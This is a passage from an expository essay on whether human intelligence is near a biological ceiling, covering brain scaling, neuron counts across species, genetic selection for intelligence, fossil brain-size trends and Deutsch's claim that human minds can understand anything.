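The calculation contains two mistakes with opposite effects. The engineers thought that white matter fills about 90 per cent of the brain, while Hofman puts it at about 35 per cent, so thickening the axons would enlarge the brain much less than they supposed. But they also forgot that axons in a larger brain have to be longer, which takes up more space. With both corrections, and leaving blood vessels aside, doubling the speed of signals would make the brain about 2.6 times as large and let signals cross it about 45 per cent faster. That is a larger gain than 25 per cent, but still a poor one for so much extra tissue.

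A more serious problem is that the calculation keeps the number of synapses fixed. If the brain's synapses and volume both doubled, a signal would take 26 per cent longer to cross the brain but would reach twice as many memories, so the number of memories consulted per second would rise by nearly 60 per cent. By the engineers' own definition, the larger brain would be considerably more intelligent.

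The definition is also doubtful because, by design, it leaves out the quality of the method. Under it, a person who searches a telephone book page by page would rank above one who keeps halving the pages left to search, because the first makes more comparisons.

The essay is inconsistent about how close the human brain is to the best possible one. In the body, the best possible brain has about twice our volume, and ours performs 20 to 30 per cent below it. The conclusion puts us within 10 to 20 per cent of the "absolute maximum", without explaining the change. The essay also repeats the myth that people use less than a tenth of their mental capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the brain is almost perfectly arranged.

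Two of its points hold up better. The first is that heat and blood supply would not limit the brain's growth until it was much larger. Blood fills about a fourteenth of the brain, and each doubling of the diameter doubles that share, so the diameter could double almost three times before blood took up half the space. The second is that improving a single component achieves little. If signals crossed the brain instantly, the total of 20 milliseconds would fall only to 10, because the synapses would take as long as before. A tenfold improvement would require faster axons, faster synapses and shorter pulses together.

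### Hofman's geometry

Michel Hofman, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, started from measurements of monkey, ape and human brains. Across these species, the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local wiring, grows almost in proportion to the volume of the whole brain. White matter grows as brain volume to the power 1.24, so doubling brain volume multiplies white matter by about 2.4.

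Hofman used this rule to describe a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, about 2.1 times the volume of ours. It would have some 1,470 cubic centimetres of white matter, about 2.6 times as much as we have. White matter would make up about half of its brain, compared with about a third of ours. The rule may overestimate this share, since it gives about 41 per cent for a brain of our size, and the measured figure is about 35 per cent.

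If the cortex takes a growing share of the brain, the other parts must eventually shrink, including the cerebellum and the brainstem, which controls breathing and heartbeat. In Hofman's model, the combined volume of these other parts rises with brain size until the brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then falls. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres the cortex would fill the entire brain, leaving no brainstem, so no animal could come close to that size without a different design. Hofman therefore treats 3,500 cubic centimetres as the practical limit, beyond which a larger brain would be less efficient.

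He also reports an older calculation based on the folds of the cortex. Long axons leave each fold through an opening at its base, and the folds get narrower as a brain grows. The total area of these openings is greatest at a brain volume of about 2,800 cubic centimetres, and beyond that the axons have less space to pass through.

All these limits are well above today's brain volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Yet Hofman (2001), in *Brain evolution in hominids*, wrote that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", and he repeated the claim in 2014. His geometry doesn't support "nearly", because a brain at his practical limit would be two and a half times the size of ours. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled over about 2.5 million years, so by his figures we could be little more than halfway through growth of that kind.

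Hofman places modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum in his model. But the curve that peaks at 3,500 cubic centimetres shows the volume of the brain outside the cortex, and he treats its peak as the peak of processing power. This is strange because he measures intelligence by the complexity of the cortex, which keeps growing beyond that point. He also relies on Cochrane and colleagues for the claim that the human brain is only 20 to 30 per cent below the best possible, and he agrees with them that evolution could not improve all the brain's components at once. Without their essay, his model allows a good deal of growth and doesn't show how much intelligence it would bring.

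Hofman's main stated assumption is that larger brains would keep the primate design. His limits are for a brain that evolution keeps enlarging in the same proportions. He accepts that new structures or more specialised regions might evolve, although he sees no easy path to them. Larger brains would also make birth more difficult and need more energy, but these problems are separate from the geometry, and Hofman doubts that either sets the limit.

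### Larger brains with fewer neurons

Some animals already have brains larger than Hofman's limit. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.4 kilograms and a fin whale's about 7.1, and a kilogram of brain occupies a little less than 1,000 cubic centimetres. These animals aren't primates, so they don't contradict his model, but they show that brains can work at such sizes. Volume alone doesn't determine intelligence, or these animals would be more intelligent than humans.

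One explanation is that they have fewer neurons in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times as many as in a human's. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex, although twice the size of ours, had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

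The team got these figures with a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind brain tissue in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain, stir the liquid until it is uniform, and count the nuclei in small samples. A stain that attaches to neurons shows how many of the nuclei are from neurons. The older method, stereology, counts cells inside small frames spread over thin slices of tissue and scales the result up to the whole brain.

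The counts in the table come from the fractionator, except the one for the pilot whale. Most of them appear in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025).

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | 37.2 billion by stereology (disputed) |
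| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

The minke whale's brain is almost 18 times as heavy as a baboon's, but its cortex has about the same number of neurons. Primates fit many more neurons into each gram. In most other mammals, neurons become larger and more widely spaced as the cortex grows, so doubling the number of neurons makes the cortex about three times as heavy. In primates, doubling the number makes it only slightly more than twice as heavy. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate that a primate cortex weighing as much as the minke whale's, about two kilograms, would have 35.9 billion neurons. That is more than twice the human number, and the whole brain would still be smaller than Hofman's limit of 3,500 cubic centimetres.

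Even the human count is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the widely quoted figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain to a study of four men. With only four brains, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A study of five women using the same technique found an average of 67 billion, and the second-lightest of the five brains had the most neurons. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each of them some people had about twice as many neurons as others. The gap between humans and elephants remains under all of these figures, but the samples are too small to show how much a person gains from a larger brain.

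### The pilot whale dispute

The pilot whale would contradict this picture if the higher count were right. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the number that the same method gives for people. Their estimates for the ten animals they studied ranged from 29 to 46 billion. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain humans' superior cognitive abilities.

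Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think stereology has greatly overcounted the neurons of whales. An earlier study used it to estimate 12.8 billion for the minke whale, four times their own figure. They also point out that *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014) predicted low counts for whales from the brains of relatives such as pigs and giraffes. By the same rules, the cortex of a pilot whale should have only about 3 billion neurons.

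They blame the small number of cells counted. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each one represented nearly 190 million in the final estimate. But a random sample of about 200 cells should be off by only about 7 per cent. Small samples alone cannot easily explain a twelvefold difference, especially when all ten animals gave high figures. The samples would also have to miss the parts of the cortex where neurons are sparse.

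As Goriely notes, the fractionator's stain does not mark every type of neuron, so the method could undercount if whales have many that it misses. The minke figure also comes from doubling the count for half of one animal's brain. But the team processed that entire half, and the two methods gave fairly similar numbers for the minke's other brain cells. The low count also fits the pattern in other mammals, so it is more likely than the high one. Nobody has yet published a fractionator count for a pilot whale, which would be the most direct test.

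If pilot whales have 37 billion cortical neurons, evolution has already built a cortex with far more neurons than ours, and the extra neurons were not enough to produce human abilities. If they have 3 billion, the human cortex has more neurons than any other reliably counted so far, and we can learn little from large whale brains about what a larger primate brain could do.

### The dense brains of birds

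Birds can pack neurons more tightly than primates do. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted the neurons of 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016), a macaw has more neurons than a macaque in its forebrain, the part that handles complex behaviour, although the macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

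Some animals with these small brains match or outperform great apes on a common test of self-control. Food is placed inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that ravens and chimpanzees both succeeded every time, though a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's. Jackdaws did better than gorillas and bonobos, whose brains are 70 to 94 times as large as theirs.

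The same test also shows that neuron counts alone do not predict performance. Parrots, whose brains are about as large and as densely packed with neurons as those of crows, succeeded in only 45 per cent of trials, against an average of 96 per cent for the crow family, according to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*. The test may be a bad measure of what parrots can do, since they often match crows on difficult problems. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the link between neuron numbers and mental ability is too noisy to predict how an animal will behave, especially when the species are distantly related and have very different brains. Neuron numbers do seem to matter within a group. Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, connect them with how often birds invent new behaviour.

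Birds matter to the argument about a ceiling mainly because of how densely their neurons are packed. Hofman's limits and the engineers' calculations are both based on the spacing of neurons in primates. If neurons took up half the space, the same number would fit in a brain about 21 per cent narrower, and signals travelling at the same speed would arrive about a fifth sooner. Alternatively, a brain of the same size could hold twice as many neurons. Either change would ease the trade-off between size and delay without any new kind of cell.

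Evolution may not be able to give a brain as large as ours the densely packed neurons found in birds. A walnut-sized brain needs few long axons, but a human brain must carry signals over ten centimetres or more. Fast signals over that distance need thick axons, which take up space however small the neurons are. Smaller neurons may also have room for fewer synapses, and their axons cannot be much thinner than the finest ones in mammals without firing by accident. No bird has a brain even a tenth as heavy as ours, so no living example shows whether such dense packing would work in a brain the size of ours.

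## Whether evolution should be expected to keep raising human intelligence

By Hofman's geometry, a primate brain could reach about two and a half times the size of ours before further growth made it less efficient. That leaves evolution room, but room alone does not enlarge a brain. The expectation that human intelligence will go on rising depends on three claims:

1. People still differ genetically in ways that affect their intelligence.
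2. More intelligent people leave more descendants.
3. No barrier stops the process.

If all three held for long enough, average intelligence would rise. Biologists can work out how fast with a formula that plant and animal breeders use.

### The breeder's equation

R = h²S

- S is the selection differential. It is the gap between the average of a whole generation and the average of those who become parents, counting each parent once for every child.
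- h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up. Parents pass these effects on reliably.
- R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next.

Suppose intelligence test scores average 100, and people with higher scores have slightly more children, so the parents average 102.5. S is then 2.5. If h² is 0.4, R is 1, and the children average 101. The children don't inherit the other 1.5 points because part of the parents' advantage came from good schools, from luck on the day of the test, or from combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up. At this rate the average would rise by 15 points, one standard deviation on most tests, in 15 generations, or about 400 years.

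Evolution can therefore be quick, but its direction depends on the sign of S. If clever and less clever people have equally many children, S is zero and selection does not change the average, however much heritable variation there is. If clever people have fewer children, the average falls. Natural selection has no goal, so a trait that has risen for a million years does not keep rising once S turns negative. Some selection is needed even to keep intelligence at the same level, because new mutations arise in every generation and most of those that affect the brain harm it.

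### How much variation is left

The claim about variation is the most secure of the three. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that genes account for as much as 40 per cent of the differences between people in how long they stay in education. No single variant (a place in the genome where people's DNA differs) has a large effect, and among Icelanders the strongest accounts for only 0.1 per cent of these differences.

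The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that much higher intelligence is genetically possible because so many variants each have a small effect. Everybody inherits one copy of a variant from each parent, so if its "plus" and "minus" versions are equally common, a quarter of people have no plus copies, half have one and a quarter have two. With N such variants, all with equal effects that add up, the average person has N plus copies out of a possible 2N, and the standard deviation is √(N/2). A person with all 2N plus copies would have N more than the average, which is N ÷ √(N/2), or √(2N), standard deviations above it.

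| Variants (N) | Plus copies in the average person | Standard deviation | Plus copies in the best possible person | Distance from average to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 2,000 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 71 | 20,000 | 141 |

Hsu thought 10,000 was a reasonable guess for the number of genetic variants that affect intelligence. The best possible genotype would then be 141 standard deviations above average in the genetic part of the trait, or 100 standard deviations in test scores if genes account for half the variation in them. The cleverest of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived should be about seven above average. Nobody comes near the best genotype, because getting every copy that raises intelligence by chance is like tossing 20,000 heads in a row.

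The result depends on its assumptions even before accounting for biology. If selection has already raised the frequency of each plus version to 90 per cent, the distance shrinks from 141 to about 47.

A more serious problem is that the sum assumes effects keep adding up. Geneticists estimate each variant's effect from people who exist, nearly all of them within four or five standard deviations of the average, and the sum extends those estimates about thirty times further. Height shows what can go wrong, because it also depends on thousands of small effects. Its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so a gain of 100 standard deviations would produce a person almost 9 metres tall, five times normal height. With the same proportions, the body would weigh 125 times as much but its bones would have only 25 times the cross-section, so each square centimetre of bone would carry five times the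 load.

For similar reasons, the combined effect of many genetic variants on the brain may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Suppose a thousand variants each make neurons fire a little more readily. Any one of them might sharpen thought slightly in an ordinary brain, but all of them together might cause seizures. Many variants also affect more than one part of the body, so the set that raised test scores most could be dangerous for the heart.

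Hsu's best evidence is selective breeding, which has carried crops and farm animals far outside the range of their ancestors. In an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, breeders raised the oil content of maize from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent in roughly a hundred generations. Small genetic effects can therefore keep adding up well beyond the range of the starting population. Selection can also cause harm. Chickens bred for rapid growth, for example, often have failing legs and hearts. A human population could probably go some way past its present best without running out of variation. Ten standard deviations, a fraction of Hsu's 141, would be enough to exceed everyone who has ever lived. But the figure of 141 is a theoretical measure of variation, and it is little help in judging where a ceiling for human brains lies.

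### Two million years of growth, then none

The strongest reason to expect human intelligence to keep rising is the past growth of our ancestors' brains. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) collected 985 measurements of skull capacity covering the last ten million years and looked for when the trend changed. The brains of *Australopithecus*, an upright relative with a body the size of a chimpanzee's, stayed at about 450 cubic centimetres from 3.5 to 2 million years ago. Around 2.1 million years ago, near the beginnings of our own genus, *Homo*, growth accelerated to a rate that would more than double brain size in a million years. About 1.5 million years ago, it slowed to a rate that would increase brain size by roughly half in the same time. Together, the two phases roughly tripled the size of our ancestors' brains.

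Brains in the human lineage grew by about 900 cubic centimetres in 2.5 million years, or some 100,000 generations, which averages 0.009 cubic centimetres per generation. If heritability was one half, the breeder's equation implies that steady growth at this rate required parents' brains to be only about a fiftieth of a cubic centimetre larger than average. Chance differences in who had children would usually outweigh selection this weak, so it seems more likely that selection was stronger in some periods and absent or reversed in others.

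*Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (University of Tübingen, 2026) describes how Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati compared three-dimensional measurements of 87 *Homo* skulls with six models of evolutionary change. Random change and long periods of stasis explained the differences between skulls better than sustained selection for larger brains did. Hubbe and Harvati think brains grew mainly when constraints loosened, for instance when new tools or habits brought in more food. Selection may still have been important, because selection that keeps changing direction can leave a pattern much like random drift, and 87 skulls spanning two million years are too few to distinguish the two well.

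Some branches of the human family did not follow the trend. *Homo naledi* in southern Africa and *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores still had small brains within the last few hundred thousand years, long after their relatives' brains had grown. Selection therefore did not favour larger brains in every lineage.

Neanderthals had larger brains than people today, averaging 1,459 cubic centimetres against about 1,330, according to *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), by DeSilva's team. But *Homo sapiens* of the last ice age and earlier averaged 1,458, about the same as the Neanderthals they met. Neanderthals still died out about 40,000 years ago. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (2026) predicts from differences in brain anatomy that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* differed in mental ability by 0.14 standard deviations or less, well within the range among living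 populations. If that is right, neither brain size nor intelligence explains why only *Homo sapiens* survived.

### Whether brains have shrunk

The 2021 analysis also found that human brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. The fitted rate of shrinkage was fifty times the earlier rate of growth, enough to reduce brain volume by about a tenth in 3,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others, as ants do in large colonies, so each person could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy.

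In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected to the sample. More than half the skulls, 578 of them, belonged to the most recent century, while only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Farming and cities also arrived at different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date would be surprising. Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls from each century, repeated the test and found no change near 3,000 years ago. They concluded that brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

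DeSilva's team replied that averaging by century gives a single skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They removed a questionable collection, added others and compared the periods directly. They found that people today have brains 100 to 150 cubic centimetres smaller than people did before the end of the last ice age. The gap remained when they substituted a worldwide survey of 5,288 skulls. They also listed many earlier studies that had found a decline in Europe, Africa, China and Australia. Smaller bodies explain only part of the decline. The 2021 paper cites an estimate that losing about 5 kilograms of body weight should have shrunk the brain by only 22 cubic centimetres.

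The reply makes the better case that brains are smaller now, but not that they shrank 3,000 years ago, because there are still few samples from that period. How much thinking ability was lost with that volume is a separate question. In Discover's *Has there been a decrease in brain size among modern humans*, Villmoare argues that complex societies should require more thought, because people face more competition for mates and have more alliances to manage.

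Both sides of this dispute accept that *Homo sapiens* brains did not grow at any point in the last 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations. That matters more than their disagreement for whether we should expect evolution to keep raising intelligence. In the earlier example, 15 generations were enough for a change of a full standard deviation, so the lack of growth needs an explanation.

### Why a trait stops rising

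Selection enlarges a trait only while a further increase raises the average number of surviving children. Suppose that in some ancient population the first 100 cubic centimetres of extra brain would add an average of 0.10 surviving children, the next 100 would add 0.06 and the next 100 would add 0.03. If hunger and difficult births reduced the average by 0.05 with each addition, the brain would grow by 200 cubic centimetres and stop. Further growth would be physically possible and would still raise intelligence, but it would leave people with fewer surviving children on average. Selection would then work against people whose brains were larger or smaller than the size at this balance point, which biologists call stabilising selection.

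The best-documented drawback of a large brain is the food it needs. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reports that humans spend a fifth or more of their energy on the brain, while other primates spend 8 to 10 per cent and most other mammals 3 to 5 per cent. The paper describes how our ancestors may have met this need with richer food, above all cooked food, which yields more energy in less time and can be digested with a smaller gut. A study covered by the news site PsyPost (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*) attributes the slowing of brain growth about 300,000 years ago to limited energy and a changing climate.

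Larger brains also make birth harder, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and a much wider pelvis would change how women stand and walk. Human babies therefore do most of their brain growth after birth, and they are helpless for years while they do it. Luppi and colleagues point out that a long childhood also gives the young time to explore and their elders time to teach. But it delays reproduction, and families that reproduce later grow more slowly. If two families both double in number every generation, one with generations of 20 years and the other with generations of 25, then after a century the first has grown 32-fold and the second 16-fold.

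*Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, examines trade-offs within thinking itself. Many mental abilities seem to work best at a middle level. Stimulant drugs tend to help people who concentrate poorly, but can make people who already concentrate well perform worse. People whose attention never wanders from a task may miss what is happening around them. Memory can also be too strong, as in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, who suffer because they cannot stop remembering. On this view, a person of ordinary abilities may be near a compromise among several needs, and raising one ability lowers another.

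Some of these trade-offs are harder to avoid than others. The compromise between focus and alertness may be inherent in attention, and could limit any creature with only one pair of eyes. The limit set by food depends on how much food is available. Hills and Hertwig's examples also concern memory and attention rather than general ability. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which would be hard to explain if every gain in one ability brought a loss in another. Their argument is a good reason to expect side effects from any particular enhancement, but a weaker reason to think that overall ability can't rise.

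### Which way selection has pushed

Fossils show the size of brains but not their ability, so geneticists have looked for selection in DNA. Their main tool is the polygenic score, which statistically predicts a trait from many small genetic effects. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of living people with, for example, how long each stayed in education, and use the results to give each variant a small weight. A person's score is the sum of the weights for the variants they carry, so it can also be calculated from the DNA of someone who died 8,000 years ago.

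Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, assembled DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the last 18,000 years. The main difficulty in such work is that migration can change variant frequencies without selection, as it did when farmers moved into Europe and brought their own mixture of variants. The team therefore predicted variant frequencies from how closely each person was related to every other, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. A variant that shifts in the same direction in many places for thousands of years, by more than ancestry can explain, has probably been under selection.

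They found 479 places in the genome that pass this test, and estimate that the true number runs into thousands. Scores for several complex traits moved too:

| Score | Change in 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Household income today | +1.12 |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

Most of the rise in the intelligence and schooling scores came before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend faded towards zero. Scores for brain volume did not change detectably. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks welcomes the findings as confirmation of his argument, made almost twenty years earlier, that human evolution was speeding up.

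The increase of 0.74 standard deviations is in the genetic score, not in intelligence, and the score captures only part of the genetic differences between people. If a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of only 0.23 standard deviations in the results, or about 3.5 IQ points. The variants that the score misses may also have changed, which would make the total larger, but the score can't show whether they did.

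### Why scores are hard to compare across time

Earlier claims of this kind have failed. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes how geneticists reported strong selection on height in Europe, then discovered in 2019 that population stratification explained all or nearly all of it. Stratification means groups with slightly different ancestry also differ in the trait for other reasons, such as diet, so the weights in genetic scores pick up ancestry by mistake. Akbari and colleagues used height to check their correction for this problem. Height scores showed an overwhelming trend without the correction and none with it. They also repeated the schooling test with weights from East Asian populations, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to ancient Europe's, and still found the rise. Weights from comparisons within families,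 which stratification cannot distort, gave a weaker result in the same direction.

Even without that error, a score can measure something other than ability. Parents' genes affect children both through inheritance and through the home the parents provide. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* examined 1,095 children and both their parents. A child whose education score was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at age 16, but only 0.22 better after adjusting for the parents' scores. About a third of the score's apparent effect therefore reflects something about the families.

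What a genetic score predicts also depends on the society. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compares people born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. The share with university degrees rose from 9 to 31 per cent across these groups, and the same kind of score predicted schooling better in the later ones. Because the relation changed this much in 24 years, we can't assume that it held among early farmers, who had no schools. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* makes a similar point about intelligence scores, whose weights come from tests shaped by Western education.

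Akbari and colleagues share these doubts, noting that the variants linked to more schooling and higher intelligence scores overlap heavily with those that protect against diabetes-related traits. Selection may have acted on body fat or disease and made the test-score variants more common as a side effect. Their data also cover only one region. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, looked for selection in five regions and found 31 clear signals, but with only 7,244 people across all five, they could hardly detect the thousands of tiny shifts that matter for a trait like intelligence. We can conclude only that variants now linked to test performance became more common in western Eurasia for some thousands of years, for reasons nobody has identified.

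### Selection in modern populations

Researchers can measure selection in recent generations by counting children. Kong and colleagues calculated a genetic score for education for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84. Counting each woman once for every child she had lowers the average score by 0.084 ÷ 2.84, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Children get half their DNA from their mothers, so the mothers' share of the change is 0.015 standard deviations per generation. The pattern was weaker in men. People with high scores also became parents later, which slows their genetic contribution further. Together, these effects lower the average score by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

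This is the breeder's equation with S below zero, and the change is much faster than the ancient trend. At the Icelandic rate, the rise of 0.63 in the schooling score since farming began would disappear in little more than 600 years. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores, but the decline would still be much faster than the ancient rise if the estimate were off by a factor of two.

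The effect on test results is small, with the genetic score implying a loss of 0.038 IQ points per decade. Kong and colleagues think that the full genetic component, most of which the score misses, could be falling by 0.30 points per decade if the missing part relates to childbearing and test results in the same way. Average test performance rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978. Most researchers attribute this rise, known as the Flynn effect, to changes in schooling, technology and living conditions. Measured ability can therefore rise quickly while the genetic component declines, so a rise in test scores does not show which way evolution is going.

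The Icelandic decline comes from the timing of births. Among women, the link between the score and the number of children vanishes if births at 21 or younger are left out. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, found a related pattern in 409,629 British people. Scores that predict more education and higher earnings went with fewer children in two successive generations. The effect was strongest among people with little money or schooling, and it reversed among women who first gave birth at 22 or later. Their explanation is that a higher wage makes children easier to afford but also increases the pay lost for each year spent looking after them. Among poorer people and single parents the lost pay matters more, and at higher incomes the two effects roughly cancel.

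*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women, as it did in records from several Nordic countries. These patterns seem unlikely to last for thousands of years, because wages, childcare and the age at which people marry can all change within a lifetime, and S changes with them.

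More intelligent people therefore do not leave more descendants in the populations that researchers have measured best, at least so far as education scores track intelligence. They may have done so in the past and may do so again.

### Has culture ended the process?

James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), goes further, concluding that human intelligence is a natural ceiling for any species anywhere. He builds on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language among the major transitions in the history of life. In Miles's account, cheating keeps groups of clever animals small until their brains become complex enough for shared concepts. Culture then replaces kinship in holding enormous groups together. Once behaviour depends on culture, selection has nothing left to act on, so the species' intelligence stays at the level it had already reached. Miles concludes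 that beings on other planets would have stopped at the same level, with an average IQ of about 100.

The genetic evidence contradicts the central step in Miles's argument. Selection occurs whenever heritable differences between people are associated with how many children they have. Culture changes which differences those are, and Akbari and colleagues found hundreds of variants under selection long after people had language, some of them apparently in response to farming and crowded settlements. Modern Icelanders are still evolving. Miles's claim that no steady pressure now pushes intelligence upwards is better supported, but such a pressure could return if conditions changed. He also bases his conclusion about every species in the universe on a single case.

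### The evolutionary optimality challenge

If brains stopped growing because extra intelligence no longer brought a net benefit, perhaps people are already as intelligent as they ought to be. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg examined this worry in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), an essay about enhancing people through drugs, genetic changes and other means. They called it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? They thought anyone proposing a change should answer this question, because a body that evolution has tuned for so long is easy to damage. They listed three kinds of good answer.

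The trade-offs that shaped human intelligence have changed. A brain that needed another 5 watts would use about 100 more kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a banana. That could endanger a forager in a bad season, but many people in rich countries would welcome burning the extra calories. Caesarean sections also make a baby's large head much less dangerous for mother and child during birth. An enhancement can therefore be worth having today even if it would have killed more of our ancestors than it helped.

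**Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution can miss an improvement that would have been useful even in ancient conditions. Some designs, such as nerves made of metal wire, are out of its reach altogether. Others can be reached only through intermediate forms that are worse than the current one. The appendix is a standard example. A slightly smaller one might block and become inflamed more easily, so selection could keep it from shrinking away even if people would be better off without it. Other improvements have had too little time to spread, since a variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more children needs many hundreds of generations to go from rare to common.

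**Value discordance.** The traits people want differ from the traits selection rewards. Selection would preserve a variant that made people miserable or dull if it also led them to have more children. The Icelandic data are a mild example. Kong and colleagues suspect that their score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards. Most parents would be glad to see that tendency in a child, but it has been getting rarer because people who have it start families later.

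These answers explain why people could be more intelligent than they are, but leave open whether evolution will make them so. Natural selection for intelligence could restart only if the trade-offs changed. Cheaper food and safer births reduce the drawbacks of greater intelligence, but more intelligent people would also need to have more children than others. In rich countries, nearly all children now survive whatever their parents' abilities, so intelligence has lost much of the advantage it may once have had.

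## Whether the human mind can already understand anything

Evolution may have stopped raising human intelligence only after it was high enough for us to understand anything. Some thinkers believe that our ancestors crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood. If they are right, a superintelligence would think faster and remember more than we do, but we could in principle understand all of its ideas.

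### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reaches this conclusion from the theory of computing:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of every other computer.
3. The human brain is a computer of this sort.
4. Therefore "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", where an AGI is a machine with general intelligence like ours. The only differences are in speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.

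Step 2 goes back to Turing, whose idealised computer reads one symbol at a time and follows a table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which rule to apply next. With the right table, it can run any program. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow such a table too, so in principle a person can run any program, including the program of a much cleverer mind.

In an earlier book, Deutsch called people "universal explainers" and answered the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He argued that computers can overcome any limit of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Any other limit, he said, would mean that the world is partly inexplicable, and he thought believing this was no better than believing in the supernatural.

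### From computing to understanding

An office computer from 1990 is universal in Turing's sense, apart from its finite memory, but it understands nothing. Being able to run any program is therefore not enough for understanding, which depends on the program that is running. *David Deutsch's worldview*, a set of notes on his ideas, accordingly separates the fairly uncontroversial claim about hardware, that brains are universal computers, from the claim about software, that human explanations can reach everything that has an explanation. The software claim needs its own argument.

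Deutsch bases that argument on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people gain knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that all thinking beings must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. But guessing and criticising can only find explanations that somebody is able to guess. Deutsch therefore also needs to assume that human imagination can eventually produce any explanation that any mind could, and nothing in the theory of computing implies this.

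Running a cleverer mind's program by hand would not give a person that mind's understanding. The man in Searle's thought experiment follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. If understanding arises, it belongs to the man, rules and files together. The work would also be far too slow, since a person doing one step a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of thought by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second.

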